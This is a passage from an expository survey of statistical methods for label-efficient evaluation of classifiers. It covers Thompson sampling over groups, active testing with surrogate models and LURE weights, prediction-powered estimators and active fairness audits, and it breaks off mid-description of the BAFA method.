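Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2025), in *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation*, point out that good bandit algorithms end up pulling a single arm, whereas estimating every group's mean requires samples from all groups. Ji and colleagues address this by keeping the random draws but changing the reward to fit the task.

| Task | Question | Reward for labelling an input from group g |
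|---|---|---|
| Estimation | How accurate is the classifier in each group? | The group's share of the pool times the drop in the variance of its estimated accuracy |
| Identification | Which group has the lowest accuracy? | Minus the drawn accuracy |
| Comparison | Do two groups differ? | The probability of the best-supported answer after the label |

For estimation, the evaluator uses each group's drawn accuracy to predict how likely the next label is to show an error, and from that calculates the expected drop in variance, which can be negative. For example, after eight correct predictions out of eight, a Beta(1, 1) prior becomes Beta(9, 1), with variance 0.0082. A ninth success would lower the variance to 0.0069, but an error would raise it to 0.0124. A low draw makes an error more likely and so reduces the group's expected reward, even though a group with more errors needs more labels.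 In Morikawa and colleagues' method, by contrast, a draw that suggests high variance makes the group more likely to be labelled. Averaged over many draws, Ji and colleagues' reward does favour the right groups, but the rule avoids abandoning a group mainly because the prior keeps the variance above zero.

To compare two groups, the evaluator first decides what difference is too small to matter, which Ji and colleagues set at 5 percentage points. The first group can then be worse than the second by more than this, better by more than this, or practically equal. In one example they used every test label for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The classifier's accuracy had the distribution Beta(280, 203) when it predicted a human (mean 58%) and Beta(351, 162) when it predicted a tree (mean 68%). The probability that accuracy is more than 5 points lower for humans is 96%. For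 "woman" and "man" the gap was also about 10 points, but the probability was only 82% because there were fewer labels.

### Why the ideal allocation is not Neyman's

Let p_g be group g's share of the pool, θ_g its accuracy and n_g its number of labels. The variance of the group's estimated accuracy is θ_g(1 − θ_g)/n_g. Ji and colleagues want to minimise the average of these variances, weighted by group size:

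sum over groups of p_g θ_g(1 − θ_g)/n_g.

The argument used earlier for Neyman allocation shows that n_g should be proportional to √(p_g θ_g(1 − θ_g)).

The variance of the *overall* accuracy has p_g² in place of p_g, because each group's estimate is multiplied by p_g before it enters the average, and squaring the error squares that factor too. The best n_g is then proportional to p_g√(θ_g(1 − θ_g)), which is Neyman allocation. Compared with this, the rule for estimating groups shifts labels towards small groups. In the 80/20 example the two rules give similar results:

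| Split of 100 labels (easy/hard) | Error of overall accuracy | Weighted error across groups |
|---|---|---|
| 80/20, proportional | 2.4 points | 5.1 points |
| 44/56, Neyman | 1.8 points | 3.3 points |
| 28/72, Ji and colleagues' ideal | 1.9 points | 3.1 points |

An evaluator who instead wants to minimize the larger of the two groups' variances should give the hard group 96 of the 100 labels, according to Aznag and colleagues' general formula.

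### What the prior adds and what active choice adds

Ji and colleagues tested neural networks on three image datasets (CIFAR-100, ImageNet and SVHN) and two text datasets (20 Newsgroups and DBpedia). They compared random sampling with an uninformative prior, random sampling with the informative prior, and Thompson sampling with the informative prior, which separates the gain due to the prior from the gain due to Thompson sampling. In the table below, the error columns give the weighted error of the estimated class accuracies, in percentage points, with an average of two labels per class. The label columns give the share of the test set that each method had to label to find the least accurate class. All figures are averages over 1,000 runs.

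| Dataset (classes) | Error: random | Error: with prior | Error: prior and active | Labels: random | Labels: with prior | Labels: prior and active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (100) | 30.7 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 81.1% | 83.4% | 24.9% |
| ImageNet (1,000) | 29.4 | 13.2 | 13.2 | 96.9% | 94.7% | 9.3% |
| SVHN (10) | 13.7 | 5.1 | 3.4 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 82.8% |
| 20 Newsgroups (20) | 23.9 | 12.3 | 11.7 | 53.9% | 55.4% | 16.9% |
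| DBpedia (14) | 14.9 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 11.6% |

For estimating accuracy, most of the gain comes from the informative prior. With 2,000 labels on ImageNet, this prior cuts the error from 29.4 to 13.2 points, and active choice adds nothing. At this budget, random sampling leaves roughly one class in seven with no labels, and the uninformative prior puts the accuracy of those classes at 50%. The informative prior matters less with larger budgets. At ten labels per class, it lowers the ImageNet error only from 11.8 to 9.5 points. Active choice helped on SVHN and DBpedia, but on CIFAR-100 it made the estimates slightly worse at all three budgets tested.

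Active choice greatly reduces the number of labels needed to find the worst class, while the prior contributes almost nothing. On ImageNet's 50,000 test images, Thompson sampling needed about 4,650 labels, fewer than five per class on average, while random sampling needed more than 48,000. On DBpedia, however, active choice needed more labels than random sampling to find the single worst class, though it found the three worst with 57% of the test set instead of 90%. Active choice also helps when some errors matter more than others. When Ji and colleagues weighted misclassifying a person ten times as heavily as other errors, active choice found the CIFAR-100 class with the highest weighted error using 2,200 labels instead of more than 9,000.

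These label counts can't be used as a stopping rule. Ji and colleagues counted a method as having found the worst class once it ranked that class first in nearly every run, which they could check against the full set of labels. An evaluator without those labels would have to rely on the Beta distributions, which may not identify the worst class with confidence. Even with all 10,000 CIFAR-100 labels, the distributions gave only a 68% probability that "lizard" was the least accurate class. That probability is about future images, since the full labels already determine the ranking within the pool.

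For comparing two classes, the informative prior again accounted for most of the reduction in labels, and active choice reduced the number by a further 5% to 35%. When two groups have similar variances, as "human" and "tree" do, splitting the labels equally is already close to ideal. On DBpedia, the average comparison took 217.5 labels with the uninformative prior, 4.3 with the informative prior, and 2.8 when active choice was added. Three labels carry very little information, so the result of such a comparison comes almost entirely from the classifier's own confidence.

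Ji and colleagues also estimated *confusion matrices*, which show how often inputs given each predicted class belong to each true class. They replaced the Beta distribution with a Dirichlet, its extension to more than two outcomes, and measured error relative to an estimate that uses the classifier's confidences and no labels. With 200 labels on CIFAR-100, they reported a relative error of 1.463 for the uninformative prior, 0.077 for the informative prior and 0.025 with active choice. These figures are hard to reconcile with an average of two labels per class, because the prior counts for only one label, and so the first label for a predicted class moves that class's estimates halfway towards the one outcome observed. The order of the methods is probably more reliable than the ratios between their errors.

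### Calibration error, where active choice can hurt

The *expected calibration error* measures how far a classifier's confidence is from its accuracy. The evaluator sorts inputs into bins by confidence and computes

sum over bins of p_b |θ_b − s_b|,

where p_b is the bin's share of the pool, θ_b its accuracy and s_b its average confidence. Ji and colleagues did not design a reward for this quantity. They used the estimation reward to learn the accuracy of ten bins and put the results into the formula.

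With 100 labels, active choice improved the estimates of bin accuracy on all five datasets, but it improved the estimate of calibration error on only three. The average relative error of the calibration error estimate fell from 41% to 22% on ImageNet and by about half on SVHN and DBpedia. It rose from 21.5% to 23.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 22.3% to 28.7% on 20 Newsgroups, where even random sampling with an uninformative prior did better, at 24.7%.

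The likely reason is that the reward suits a different target. If a classifier is overconfident in every bin, the calibration error is its average confidence minus its overall accuracy. The average confidence is known, so the evaluator only needs to estimate overall accuracy, a single average for which Neyman allocation is best. Suppose one bin holds 70% of the inputs and has an accuracy of 0.9, while nine small bins share the rest equally and have an accuracy of 0.5. Ji and colleagues' ideal split gives the large bin only 23 of 100 labels. Compared with proportional allocation, this lowers the weighted error across bins from 15.3 to 10.7 points but raises the error of the overall accuracy estimate from 3.7 to 4.7 points.

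This would also explain why active choice helped on three datasets. With 20 random labels and an uninformative prior, the estimates on those datasets were off by 199% to 900% of the true calibration error, against 77% on CIFAR-100 and 54% on 20 Newsgroups. Random errors in the bins were therefore large compared with the miscalibration. The absolute values turn errors in either direction into apparent miscalibration, so steadier bin estimates help. Ji and colleagues did not test this explanation.

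### Reusing the labels, and learning across groups

After a search for the worst class, most labels come from classes where the classifier does badly. Weighting each class by its share of the pool corrects the overall accuracy for this, but the estimates for individual classes can still be biased. If a class gets a few correct predictions early on, Thompson sampling may stop testing it and leave its accuracy overestimated. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) reports the opposite bias in simulations that searched for the higher of two averages. Both estimates were too low in 32% of trials, and neither was too low in 17%. An evaluator who needs an accurate figure for each class should reserve some labels for randomly chosen inputs.

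Ji and colleagues also treat groups as independent, so labels for one group don't help estimate another's accuracy. This is a problem when groups are combinations of attributes, such as indoor photographs taken at night, and many get few labels or none. *Active Assessment of Prediction Services as Accuracy Surface Over Attribute Combinations* (Piratla, Chakrabarty and Sarawagi, 2021) uses Gaussian processes to give similar combinations similar estimated accuracies, and labels inputs from the combination whose accuracy is most uncertain. On average, the squared error of its estimates was 80% lower than that of existing methods. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (Kawano, Li and Parker, 2026) also shares information across groups, but doesn't choose inputs adaptively. It draws a random sample with known selection probabilities, corrects each group's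 estimate with predictions, and then pulls the noisiest estimates most strongly towards a pattern fitted to all groups.

### When adaptive choice pays

Estimating accuracies differs from finding the worst class because the ideal allocation for estimation can vary only a little between classes. The standard deviation √(θ(1 − θ)) changes slowly, from 0.49 at an accuracy of 0.6 to 0.30 at an accuracy of 0.9. If half the classes have the lower accuracy and half the higher, and all are the same size, even a perfect allocation needs only about 5% fewer labels than an equal one. An adaptive rule also has to use labels to learn which classes have the lower accuracy, which can easily cancel out that 5% reduction.

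An evaluator looking for the worst class can stop testing classes with 90% accuracy after a few labels each and spend the rest on classes that might be the worst. This saves more labels when there are more classes to rule out, which fits the large saving on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and the small one on SVHN's ten.

Averages can benefit just as much if the outcomes are predictable enough. Morimoto, Goldin and Ho (2025), in *Near-Exponential Savings for Mean Estimation with Active Learning*, use early labels to learn how to divide a population, and later ones to sample the parts where outcomes still vary. With n labels, their bound on the squared error is, up to logarithmic factors,

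(ν + e^(−cn/log n))/n,

where c is a positive constant and ν is the error of the best available predictor of the outcome. When ν is close to zero, the error falls almost exponentially. Otherwise it falls in proportion to 1/n, as with random sampling, and a smaller ν only reduces the constant. In model evaluation the outcome is whether the target system answers correctly, so exponential savings would require a predictor that already knows almost exactly where the system fails.

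## Active testing: a surrogate model chooses which inputs to label

Kossen and colleagues train a second model, the surrogate, to predict the target system's loss on each input, whereas Sawade and colleagues rely on the classifier's own confidence to predict where it fails, and Ji and colleagues treat all the inputs in a group alike. The evaluator uses the surrogate's predictions to choose which inputs to label. The estimate is a weighted average of real losses, so a poor surrogate makes the estimate noisy without biasing it.

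### One round of active testing

The evaluator starts with the target's prediction for every input in the pool, and then repeats five steps.

1. Fit the surrogate to whatever labelled data is available, which at first may be only the target's training set. The surrogate gives each possible label of each input a probability.
2. For every unlabelled input, compute the *expected loss*: the target's loss under each possible label, averaged using the surrogate's probabilities.
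3. Draw one input at random, with probability proportional to its expected loss.
4. Buy its label, and record the target's actual loss and a weight that depends on the selection probability.
5. Add the label to the surrogate's training data and refit.

When the budget runs out, the estimate is the weighted average of the recorded losses.

For an error rate, the expected loss is the surrogate's probability that the target is wrong. If the target labels an image "cat" and the surrogate gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, the expected loss is 0.3. For squared error, the expected loss is the squared difference between the two models' predictions plus the surrogate's variance. If the target predicts 10, and the surrogate predicts 12 with a standard deviation of 3, the expected loss is 4 + 9 = 13. The rule therefore favours inputs where the models disagree or the surrogate's prediction is uncertain.

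Because the second step uses the target's output on the whole pool, active testing saves labels but not queries.

### Weights for sampling without replacement

In active testing, each input leaves the pool once the evaluator has drawn it, which breaks ordinary importance weights. On draw t, the weighted loss Lₜ/(N qₜ) has an expected value equal to the total loss of the *remaining* inputs divided by N, which leaves out every input drawn earlier. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, put the missing part back by adding the losses already observed:

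aₜ = Lₜ/(N qₜ) + (L₁ + … + Lₜ₋₁)/N.

Each aₜ is an unbiased estimate of the pool's mean loss. Their plain average is unbiased too, but it counts early draws more heavily, because the first loss reappears in every later term. If an evaluator drew 50 inputs uniformly from a pool of 100, the first would get a weight of 1.49 and the last 0.51. Farquhar and colleagues correct this by giving the later terms more weight in the average. The result is the *levelled unbiased risk estimator*, or LURE:

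R̂ = (v₁L₁ + … + vₙLₙ)/n, where

vₜ = 1 + (N − n)/(N − t) × [1/((N − t + 1) qₜ) − 1].

At draw t, N − t + 1 inputs are left, so the term in square brackets compares the uniform probability, 1/(N − t + 1), with the probability actually used to select the input. Under uniform sampling the term is zero, every weight is 1, and LURE is the plain average. The factor in front moves the weights towards 1 as the budget approaches the size of the pool. The selection rule may use every label collected so far, as long as it gives each remaining input some chance of being selected.

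If a pool contains four inputs with losses of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the mean loss is 0.25. Because the losses add up to 1, sampling in proportion to loss makes each input's selection probability, q, equal to its loss. With a budget of one label, the estimate is the sampled loss multiplied by a weight of 1/(4q). Drawing the largest loss gives 0.6 × 0.417 = 0.25, and drawing one of the smallest gives 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25, so any single draw gives the exact mean.

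Suppose the evaluator has a budget of two labels and draws the input with loss 0.6, then the one with loss 0.2, which has probability 0.5 among the three inputs left. Ordinary importance weights turn these losses into 0.25 and 0.10, which average 0.175. The LURE weights are 0.611 and 0.667, and the estimate is (0.367 + 0.133)/2 = 0.25. Farquhar and colleagues prove that sampling in proportion to the true losses gives the exact answer for any budget.

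They designed the weights for training models on actively chosen data. The weights improved linear regression but made neural networks slightly worse, apparently because the bias from active selection had been offsetting some of the bias from overfitting. They suggested model evaluation as a better use, since the system being tested is fixed and there is no overfitting bias to offset.

### When the surrogate overlooks an error

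Suppose the pool has 1,000 inputs and the budget is 100 labels. Uniform sampling would give each input a probability of 0.001 on the first draw. The surrogate is almost certain that the target is right about one particular input, and the rule gives it a probability of 0.00001. The evaluator happens to draw it first, and the target turns out to be wrong. The weight is

1 + (900/999) × (100 − 1) ≈ 90,

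and after division by 100, this one label adds 0.9 to the estimated error rate. If the true rate is 5%, the estimate will come out at around 95%.

An unbiased estimator can behave like this because such draws are rare. This input has about a one in a thousand chance of appearing in 100 draws, and evaluations that don't draw it miss the error. If the pool contains 20 such inputs, about 98% of evaluations will miss them all and underestimate the error rate by about 2 points, while the other 2% will give estimates that are far too high.

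Kossen and colleagues limit the weights by giving every input at least a fifth of the probability it would have under uniform sampling. The weight in the example then cannot exceed about 4.6, and the overlooked error adds 4.6 points instead of 90.

The minimum probability also makes up for a weakness in the selection rule. Sampling in proportion to loss is ideal if the evaluator knows the losses. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) shows that when the evaluator can only predict them, it is better to sample in proportion to the square root of the expected *squared* loss, because the variance depends on squared losses. For an error rate, where each loss is 0 or 1, this quantity is the square root of the probability of an error.

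The difference can determine whether active testing helps at all. If the surrogate's estimates of both groups' error rates are correct in the 80/20 example, sampling in proportion to expected loss takes 93% of the draws from the hard group. With 100 labels, the standard error is then 3.1 points, exactly the same as with uniform sampling. The square-root rule takes 64% of the draws from the hard group and reduces the standard error to 1.9 points. Kossen and colleagues' rule with its minimum probability gives about 2.3 points.

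### Why the surrogate should differ from the target

Using the target model as its own surrogate takes the least computation, but the surrogate's predictions then always match the target's. The expected loss depends only on the uncertainty in those predictions, which is the weakness of Active Risk Estimation. Suppose the target gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 for a picture of a dog. With the target as surrogate, the estimated chance of an error is 0.01. If two of five independently trained networks classify the picture as a dog, averaging their predictions gives an estimate of about 0.4. The evaluator is then about 40 times as likely to draw the picture relative to the rest of the pool, and the picture's weight is correspondingly smaller.

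Kossen and colleagues saw this on CIFAR-100. The target's own probabilities underestimated the loss on some images by orders of magnitude. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, corrected most of these underestimates. The ensemble was less accurate than the target's probabilities on images with low losses, but those images hardly affect the total.

In the experiments comparing surrogates, targets were trained on only 250 images, and up to 1,000 images were labeled from pools of 5,000. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, the target was a standard neural network. Using the target as its own surrogate did worse than uniform sampling, but a second network of the same design did better when it was refitted as labels came in. The best surrogate was a random forest, which averages many decision trees and takes much less computation to train. It made different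 mistakes from the network's, and that seems to have mattered more than accuracy.

A surrogate doesn't help just by being different from the target, though. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the target was a Bayesian neural network, a type that tends to give more trustworthy probabilities. Choosing inputs by the target's own uncertainty already beat uniform sampling. Using a random forest as the surrogate gave no further improvement, and a refitted copy of the network worked best.

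In the main experiments, Kossen and colleagues trained the target models on full datasets of about 50,000 images and chose test inputs from pools of 1,000. The surrogates were ensembles of five to ten networks of the same design as the target, trained only once. On CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling for the same precision, and on CIFAR-100 about half as many. These results are for estimates of cross-entropy, a loss that heavily penalises confident mistakes, but the reduction in labels was similar for estimates of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Adding networks to the ensemble helped more than enlarging each network, and five small networks worked better than one large one.

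Kossen and colleagues based these savings on the median squared error over 1,000 repetitions, which is insensitive to the rare evaluations in which a huge weight causes a large error. They also trained the ensembles on the target's training set. A hospital that buys a classifier without that data would have to train the surrogate on other records or on its few labeled test inputs.

### Active Surrogate Estimators: predicting the losses

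LURE fixes each weight at the moment of the draw. If an early surrogate chooses badly, the resulting weights stay in the estimate even after refitting has corrected the surrogate. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2022), in *Active Surrogate Estimators*, therefore drop the weights altogether. They average the final surrogate's expected loss eᵢ over the whole pool:

R̂ = (e₁ + … + e_N)/N.

The labels now serve only to train the surrogate. Each refit revises the prediction for every input, and a single surprising label can no longer dominate the estimate. But the estimate is no longer unbiased, because any systematic error in the surrogate carries over to it. Suppose a surrogate that is never refit estimates an error rate of 12% when the true rate is 10%. Its estimate stays 2 points off, whereas uniform sampling reaches a standard error of 2 points with 225 labels and keeps improving with more.

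An Active Surrogate Estimator doesn't use weights, so the evaluator doesn't have to choose inputs at random. LURE needs inputs with large losses, even if their labels are inherently unpredictable, while an Active Surrogate Estimator needs labels that will improve the surrogate. Suppose the target classifies two ambiguous images as cats, and a surrogate made of two networks gives each image a 50% chance of being a dog. Both networks assign 50% to the first image, but for the second, one assigns 90% and the other 10%. The expected losses are equal, but only the second image's label would show which network to trust. Kossen and colleagues designed a score called *expected weighted disagreement*, or XWED, which is zero for the first image and positive for the second. It counts disagreement more heavily when the labels in question would give the target a large loss. The evaluator always labels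 the input with the highest score.

They tested this on a target model trained on 2,000 handwritten digits, none of them sevens. The pool of 60,000 digits contained sevens in the usual proportion. The new estimator had a lower average squared error than both LURE and uniform sampling. XWED chose many sevens at first and then moved on to other digits, while the expected-loss rule kept choosing sevens after the surrogate had learned about them. LURE did no better than uniform sampling when it used XWED, because the selection probabilities no longer followed the losses.

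Another experiment used ordinary image classifiers, pools of 2,000 images and at most 50 labels. The surrogates were ensembles trained on the same 40,000 images as the targets. Kossen and colleagues kept the surrogates fixed because refitting on so few labels had made no noticeable difference, so Active Surrogate Estimators used no test labels. They still beat uniform sampling and LURE on all three datasets, although LURE had the same surrogates and up to 50 labels, and they came close to the accuracy of labelling the entire pool. On CIFAR-10, LURE also had occasional very bad runs, which showed in its average error but not in its median error.

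An evaluator cannot tell from an estimate that uses no test labels that the test inputs differ from the training data. In the experiment with the missing sevens, neither Active Surrogate Estimators nor LURE beat uniform sampling when the surrogate stayed fixed. The 2022 results therefore support using Active Surrogate Estimators when there are very few labels and the evaluator has good reason to trust the surrogate on the new inputs.

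### Prediction-Powered Active Testing: correcting with predictions

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also use predictions for the whole pool, but they keep LURE's weights and with them its lack of bias. Their method adds a control variate. A cheap model, the *proxy*, guesses a label for every input, and scoring the target against these guesses gives proxy losses gᵢ with a known average ḡ. The method replaces each true loss with

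Lᵢ − λ(gᵢ − ḡ)

and applies LURE to the result. The subtracted terms average zero over the pool, so the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, and setting λ to zero gives back ordinary LURE.

In the pool with losses 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, suppose the proxy losses are 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. With λ = 1, the adjusted losses are 0.15, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.35. Their mean is still 0.25, but an estimate from one uniform draw is now off by at most 0.10 instead of 0.35.

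The correction also changes which inputs are worth labelling. The best selection probabilities are now proportional to the size of the adjusted losses, which the evaluator again has to predict with a surrogate. An input with a large loss doesn't need a higher selection probability if the proxy already accounts for that loss. With a perfect proxy, every adjusted loss would equal the mean, so uniform sampling would estimate the mean loss exactly and any other rule would only add noise. The evaluator therefore has less to gain from active selection as the proxy improves.

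The best λ depends on the correlation ρ between the proxy-based correction and LURE's random error. It multiplies LURE's variance by 1 − ρ², so a correlation of 0.8 removes 64% of the variance. When true and proxy losses vary by similar amounts, λ = 1 reduces the variance if ρ is above ½, and λ = ½ reduces it if ρ is above ¼. The evaluator can also estimate λ from the labels as they arrive, which introduces a small bias that disappears as labels accumulate.

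Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also prove that the estimate's error approaches a normal distribution as the budget and the pool grow together. This gives a confidence interval for the estimate, with LURE as a special case. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, had computed intervals for LURE by resampling the weighted losses, but this ignores the dependence between successive draws. The new proof requires a minimum selection probability for every input, losses that are not too extreme, and a variance that stabilizes as labels accumulate, and it gives no guarantee for any particular budget.

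The experiments covered four numerical prediction tasks, with pools of about 3,900 to 63,000 inputs, and image classification with pools of 10,000. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues ran each evaluation 1,000 times, using up to 500 labels each time. The table gives results for CIFAR-10 and for Keggdirected, a numerical task about metabolic networks. It includes active statistical inference, an earlier method by Zrnic and Candès that also combines predictions with unequal sampling. Errors are median squared errors relative to uniform sampling, and coverage is the share of nominal 90% intervals that contained the true value.

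| Method | Keggdirected: error | Keggdirected: coverage | CIFAR-10: error | CIFAR-10: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 1 | 8% | 1 | 83% |
| LURE | 0.034 | 89% | 1.9 | 68% |
| Active Surrogate Estimators | 78 | none | 2.0 | none |
| Active statistical inference | 0.11 | 99% | 0.075 | 98% |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.010 | 90% | 0.13 | 90% |
| Prediction-powered, λ = ½ | 0.027 | 89% | 0.077 | 90% |
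| Prediction-powered, λ estimated | 0.012 | 88% | 0.092 | 89% |

On Keggdirected, LURE did far better than uniform sampling, whose intervals almost always missed the true value. A few inputs probably account for most of the loss there, and most uniform samples miss them. On CIFAR-10, LURE did worse than uniform sampling because the surrogate predicted the losses poorly. The prediction-powered method was much more accurate than uniform sampling on both datasets, although active statistical inference was slightly better still on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the method improved on uniform sampling with λ = ½ but not with λ = 1.

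Active Surrogate Estimators did badly in most of these tests, unlike in the 2022 results. They had the lowest error only at very small budgets on some numerical tasks. The surrogate explains much of the difference. On Keggdirected it was a linear model, and replacing it with a random forest made the estimator better than uniform sampling. But the same replacement on CIFAR-10 left the estimator much worse than uniform sampling.

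The comparison with LURE may overstate the new method's advantage. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues ran LURE on the numerical tasks with the original expected-loss rule, although the square-root version is better by their own analysis. Some of the improvement could come from the square-root rule rather than from the proxy.

The proxy certainly accounts for part of the improvement. On the four datasets where the two effects were measured separately, uniform sampling with the proxy correction beat both plain uniform sampling and LURE, and choosing inputs actively reduced the error further. *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation* (Sfyraki and Wang, 2026) found less benefit from active choice in a related setting, where inputs arrive one at a time and the evaluator decides whether to label each one. Labeling inputs uniformly at random gave intervals about as narrow as an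 even mix of uniform and uncertainty-based choice, and often narrower. The paper's analysis suggests that unreliable uncertainty estimates may not fully explain this result. An evaluator with a good proxy but no trustworthy surrogate can reasonably sample uniformly and apply the correction, which also avoids large weights.

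## Fairness audits in which queries are the scarce resource

Most of the methods so far reduce the number of labels needed, and many of them need the target's output on every input in the pool before they start. An outside auditor who checks a company's system for discrimination often has the labels already but must limit the number of queries. For example, a regulator may have a file of loan applications that records each applicant's sex and whether they repaid, but it has to pay for every decision it requests from the lender's model.

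Auditors and companies also argue about how much of a model's inner workings auditors should see. For measuring a fairness gap, such access may matter less than the number of queries. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to estimate the fairness gaps of 1,650 simple classifiers, using between 4 and 100 queries for each. More queries and larger networks improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' internal layers did.

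### Version spaces

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, began the theory of audits that choose their queries. They estimate *demographic parity*, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a positive decision:

μ(h) = P(h = 1 | group A) − P(h = 1 | group B),

where h is the classifier. This needs no reference labels. The obvious method is to query people at random from each group, which takes on the order of 1/ε² queries to get within ε of the true gap.

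To do better, Yan and Zhang assume that the auditor knows what type of model the company uses, such as a linear classifier, and how the inputs are distributed in each group. Each answer rules out every classifier of that type that would have answered differently. The classifiers that remain form the *version space*. The auditor can compute the gap of each one without further queries, and the true gap must lie between the smallest and the largest. Once that range is no wider than 2ε, its midpoint is within ε of the true gap. A query is useful only if the remaining classifiers disagree on the input, because otherwise the answer rules none of them out.

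### A lender with a single cut-off

Suppose a lender approves everyone whose credit score reaches some secret cut-off. Scores in group A are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and scores in group B from 0 to 80. For a cut-off t of up to 80, the gap in approval rates is

(1 − t/100) − (1 − t/80) = t/400.

If the cut-off t is above 80, nobody in group B gets a loan, and the gap is 1 − t/100. The auditor wants to know the gap to within 0.01 and always queries the middle of the range of possible cut-offs. If the true cut-off is 65, the audit goes as follows.

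| Score queried | Answer | Possible cut-offs | Possible gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| none yet | | 0 to 100 | 0 to 0.200 |
| 50 | refused | 50 to 100 | 0 to 0.200 |
| 75 | approved | 50 to 75 | 0.125 to 0.188 |
| 62.5 | refused | 62.5 to 75 | 0.156 to 0.188 |
| 68.75 | approved | 62.5 to 68.75 | 0.156 to 0.172 |

After four queries the auditor reports a gap of 0.164, which is off by at most 0.008. Whatever the cut-off, the auditor would need no more than six queries. Random sampling, split evenly between the groups, would need about 7,600 queries for a standard error of 0.01. The auditor still doesn't know the cut-off to within 6 points, but the gap barely changes over that range.

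The auditor can use so few queries only because of the assumption about the model. Suppose the lender also refuses everyone in group B who scores above 70. If the auditor's query at 75 was about someone in group A, all four answers stay the same and the auditor still reports a gap of 0.164, although the true gap is now 0.29.

An audit's accuracy also depends on whether its inputs represent the population of interest. Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025), in *P2NIA*, trained a model to predict incomes in California and measured its demographic parity on data from people in other US states. The true gap between the sexes was 0.01, but the estimates were off by 0.13 on average. More queries would not have helped, because the auditor was sampling from the wrong population.

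### How many queries an audit needs

In the lending example it is easy to see that the middle score is a good query. In general, Yan and Zhang define the cost of a version space V as zero if its range of gaps is at most 2ε, and otherwise as

Cost(V) = 1 + min over inputs x of (max over answers y of Cost(V after answer y to x)).

For each possible query, the auditor considers the answer that would leave the most work, and then picks the query for which this worst case is cheapest. No deterministic method can guarantee the same precision with fewer queries. If H is the set of all classifiers that the company might be using and |H| is their number, the cost is at most on the order of

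ln|H|/ε² and θ ln|H| ln(1/ε).

The first bound is close to that of random sampling. The second, which depends on the disagreement coefficient θ, can be far lower when ε is small. θ measures how much of the input distribution a set of nearly identical classifiers can disagree on. For cut-offs on a line, θ is at most 2, which is why a few queries were enough.

Computing the best query is infeasible for large classes, and Yan and Zhang show that even roughly approximating the minimum number of queries is infeasible. In their practical algorithm, a learner first guesses the company's classifier. The algorithm then searches for the classifiers with the largest and smallest gaps among those that agree with the guess on a small set of inputs, and it adds inputs to the set until the two gaps are within 2ε of each other. The auditor queries the set only after it is complete. If the company's answers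 match the guess, the audit is over. If they don't, the learner makes a new guess and the process repeats. The number of queries exceeds the minimum by a factor that depends on how many wrong guesses the learner can make and on the logarithms of the numbers of classifiers and inputs.

In the worst case, an auditor of a flexible model can do little better than sample at random. The *VC dimension* d of a class of classifiers is the largest number of inputs that they can label in every possible way. Yan and Zhang prove that for any class with a large d, some combination of classifier and input distribution requires on the order of min(d, 1/ε²) queries, even if the auditor chooses them adaptively and uses randomness. If d is much larger than 1/ε², as it would be for a large neural network at any realistic precision, this is about as many queries as random sampling needs. A method that saves queries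 on such a model has to rely on the model being easier to audit than the worst case.

Active auditing works well for linear classifiers with few features. If the inputs in each group follow a known normal distribution, the auditor can run a binary search along each of the d features, which takes on the order of d ln(d/ε) queries. The company must be willing to answer queries about invented people, because a fixed pool would not contain the inputs the search needs.

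Yan and Zhang tested their practical algorithm on logistic regression models trained on criminal records and on students' results. With 20 to 120 queries, it always left a narrower range of possible gaps than random sampling or ordinary active learning. One of the two active methods usually estimated the gap with less error than random sampling, but it was not always the same one.

### Audits that survive a change of model

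A narrow range also protects the auditor if the company later changes its model. Yan and Zhang call an audit *manipulation-proof* if every classifier that agrees with the recorded answers has a gap within ε of the reported one. In the lending example, the company could move its cut-off anywhere between 62.5 and 68.75 without contradicting its answers, and the reported gap would still be within 0.008 of the true one.

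This guarantee can require far more queries than an accurate estimate. Suppose the company refuses everyone in group B, and its model could accept or refuse any combination of the 10,000 people in group A. About 20 random queries can estimate the gap to within 0.25 with 90% probability. But the company could then change its decision for everyone the auditor did not ask about. To rule out an error above 0.25, the auditor would have to query half of group A.

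Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, object that such queries let the auditor reconstruct the model, which the company may have good reasons to keep secret. Holding the company to all its recorded answers may also prevent harmless updates. In their method, the auditor submits one person from each group and learns only the difference between the two decisions, which is 1, 0 or −1. The average difference equals the gap in approval rates however the auditor pairs people. Their bounds on the number of queries depend on how hard it is to learn these comparisons, rather than the whole model, and settle a question that Yan and Zhang left open. The secrecy is only partial, though, because an answer of 1 or −1 reveals both decisions.

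### BAFA: finding the extremes with BERT

Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, extend version spaces to language models with a method called BAFA, short for Bounded Active Fairness Auditing. It measures a gap in how well a system ranks inputs. Suppose a moderation system gives every comment a toxicity score. The *AUC*, or area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1 and a random one 0.5. The target quantity is

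ΔAUC = AUC for group A − AUC for group B.

The auditor already knows which comments are toxic and which group each one is about, and pays only for the scores.

Nobody can list all the classifiers that a language model might be equivalent to. BAFA replaces them with surrogates made by training BERT, a much smaller language model with 110 million parameters. The auditor starts with four queries, one for each combination of group and label, and then repeats these steps:

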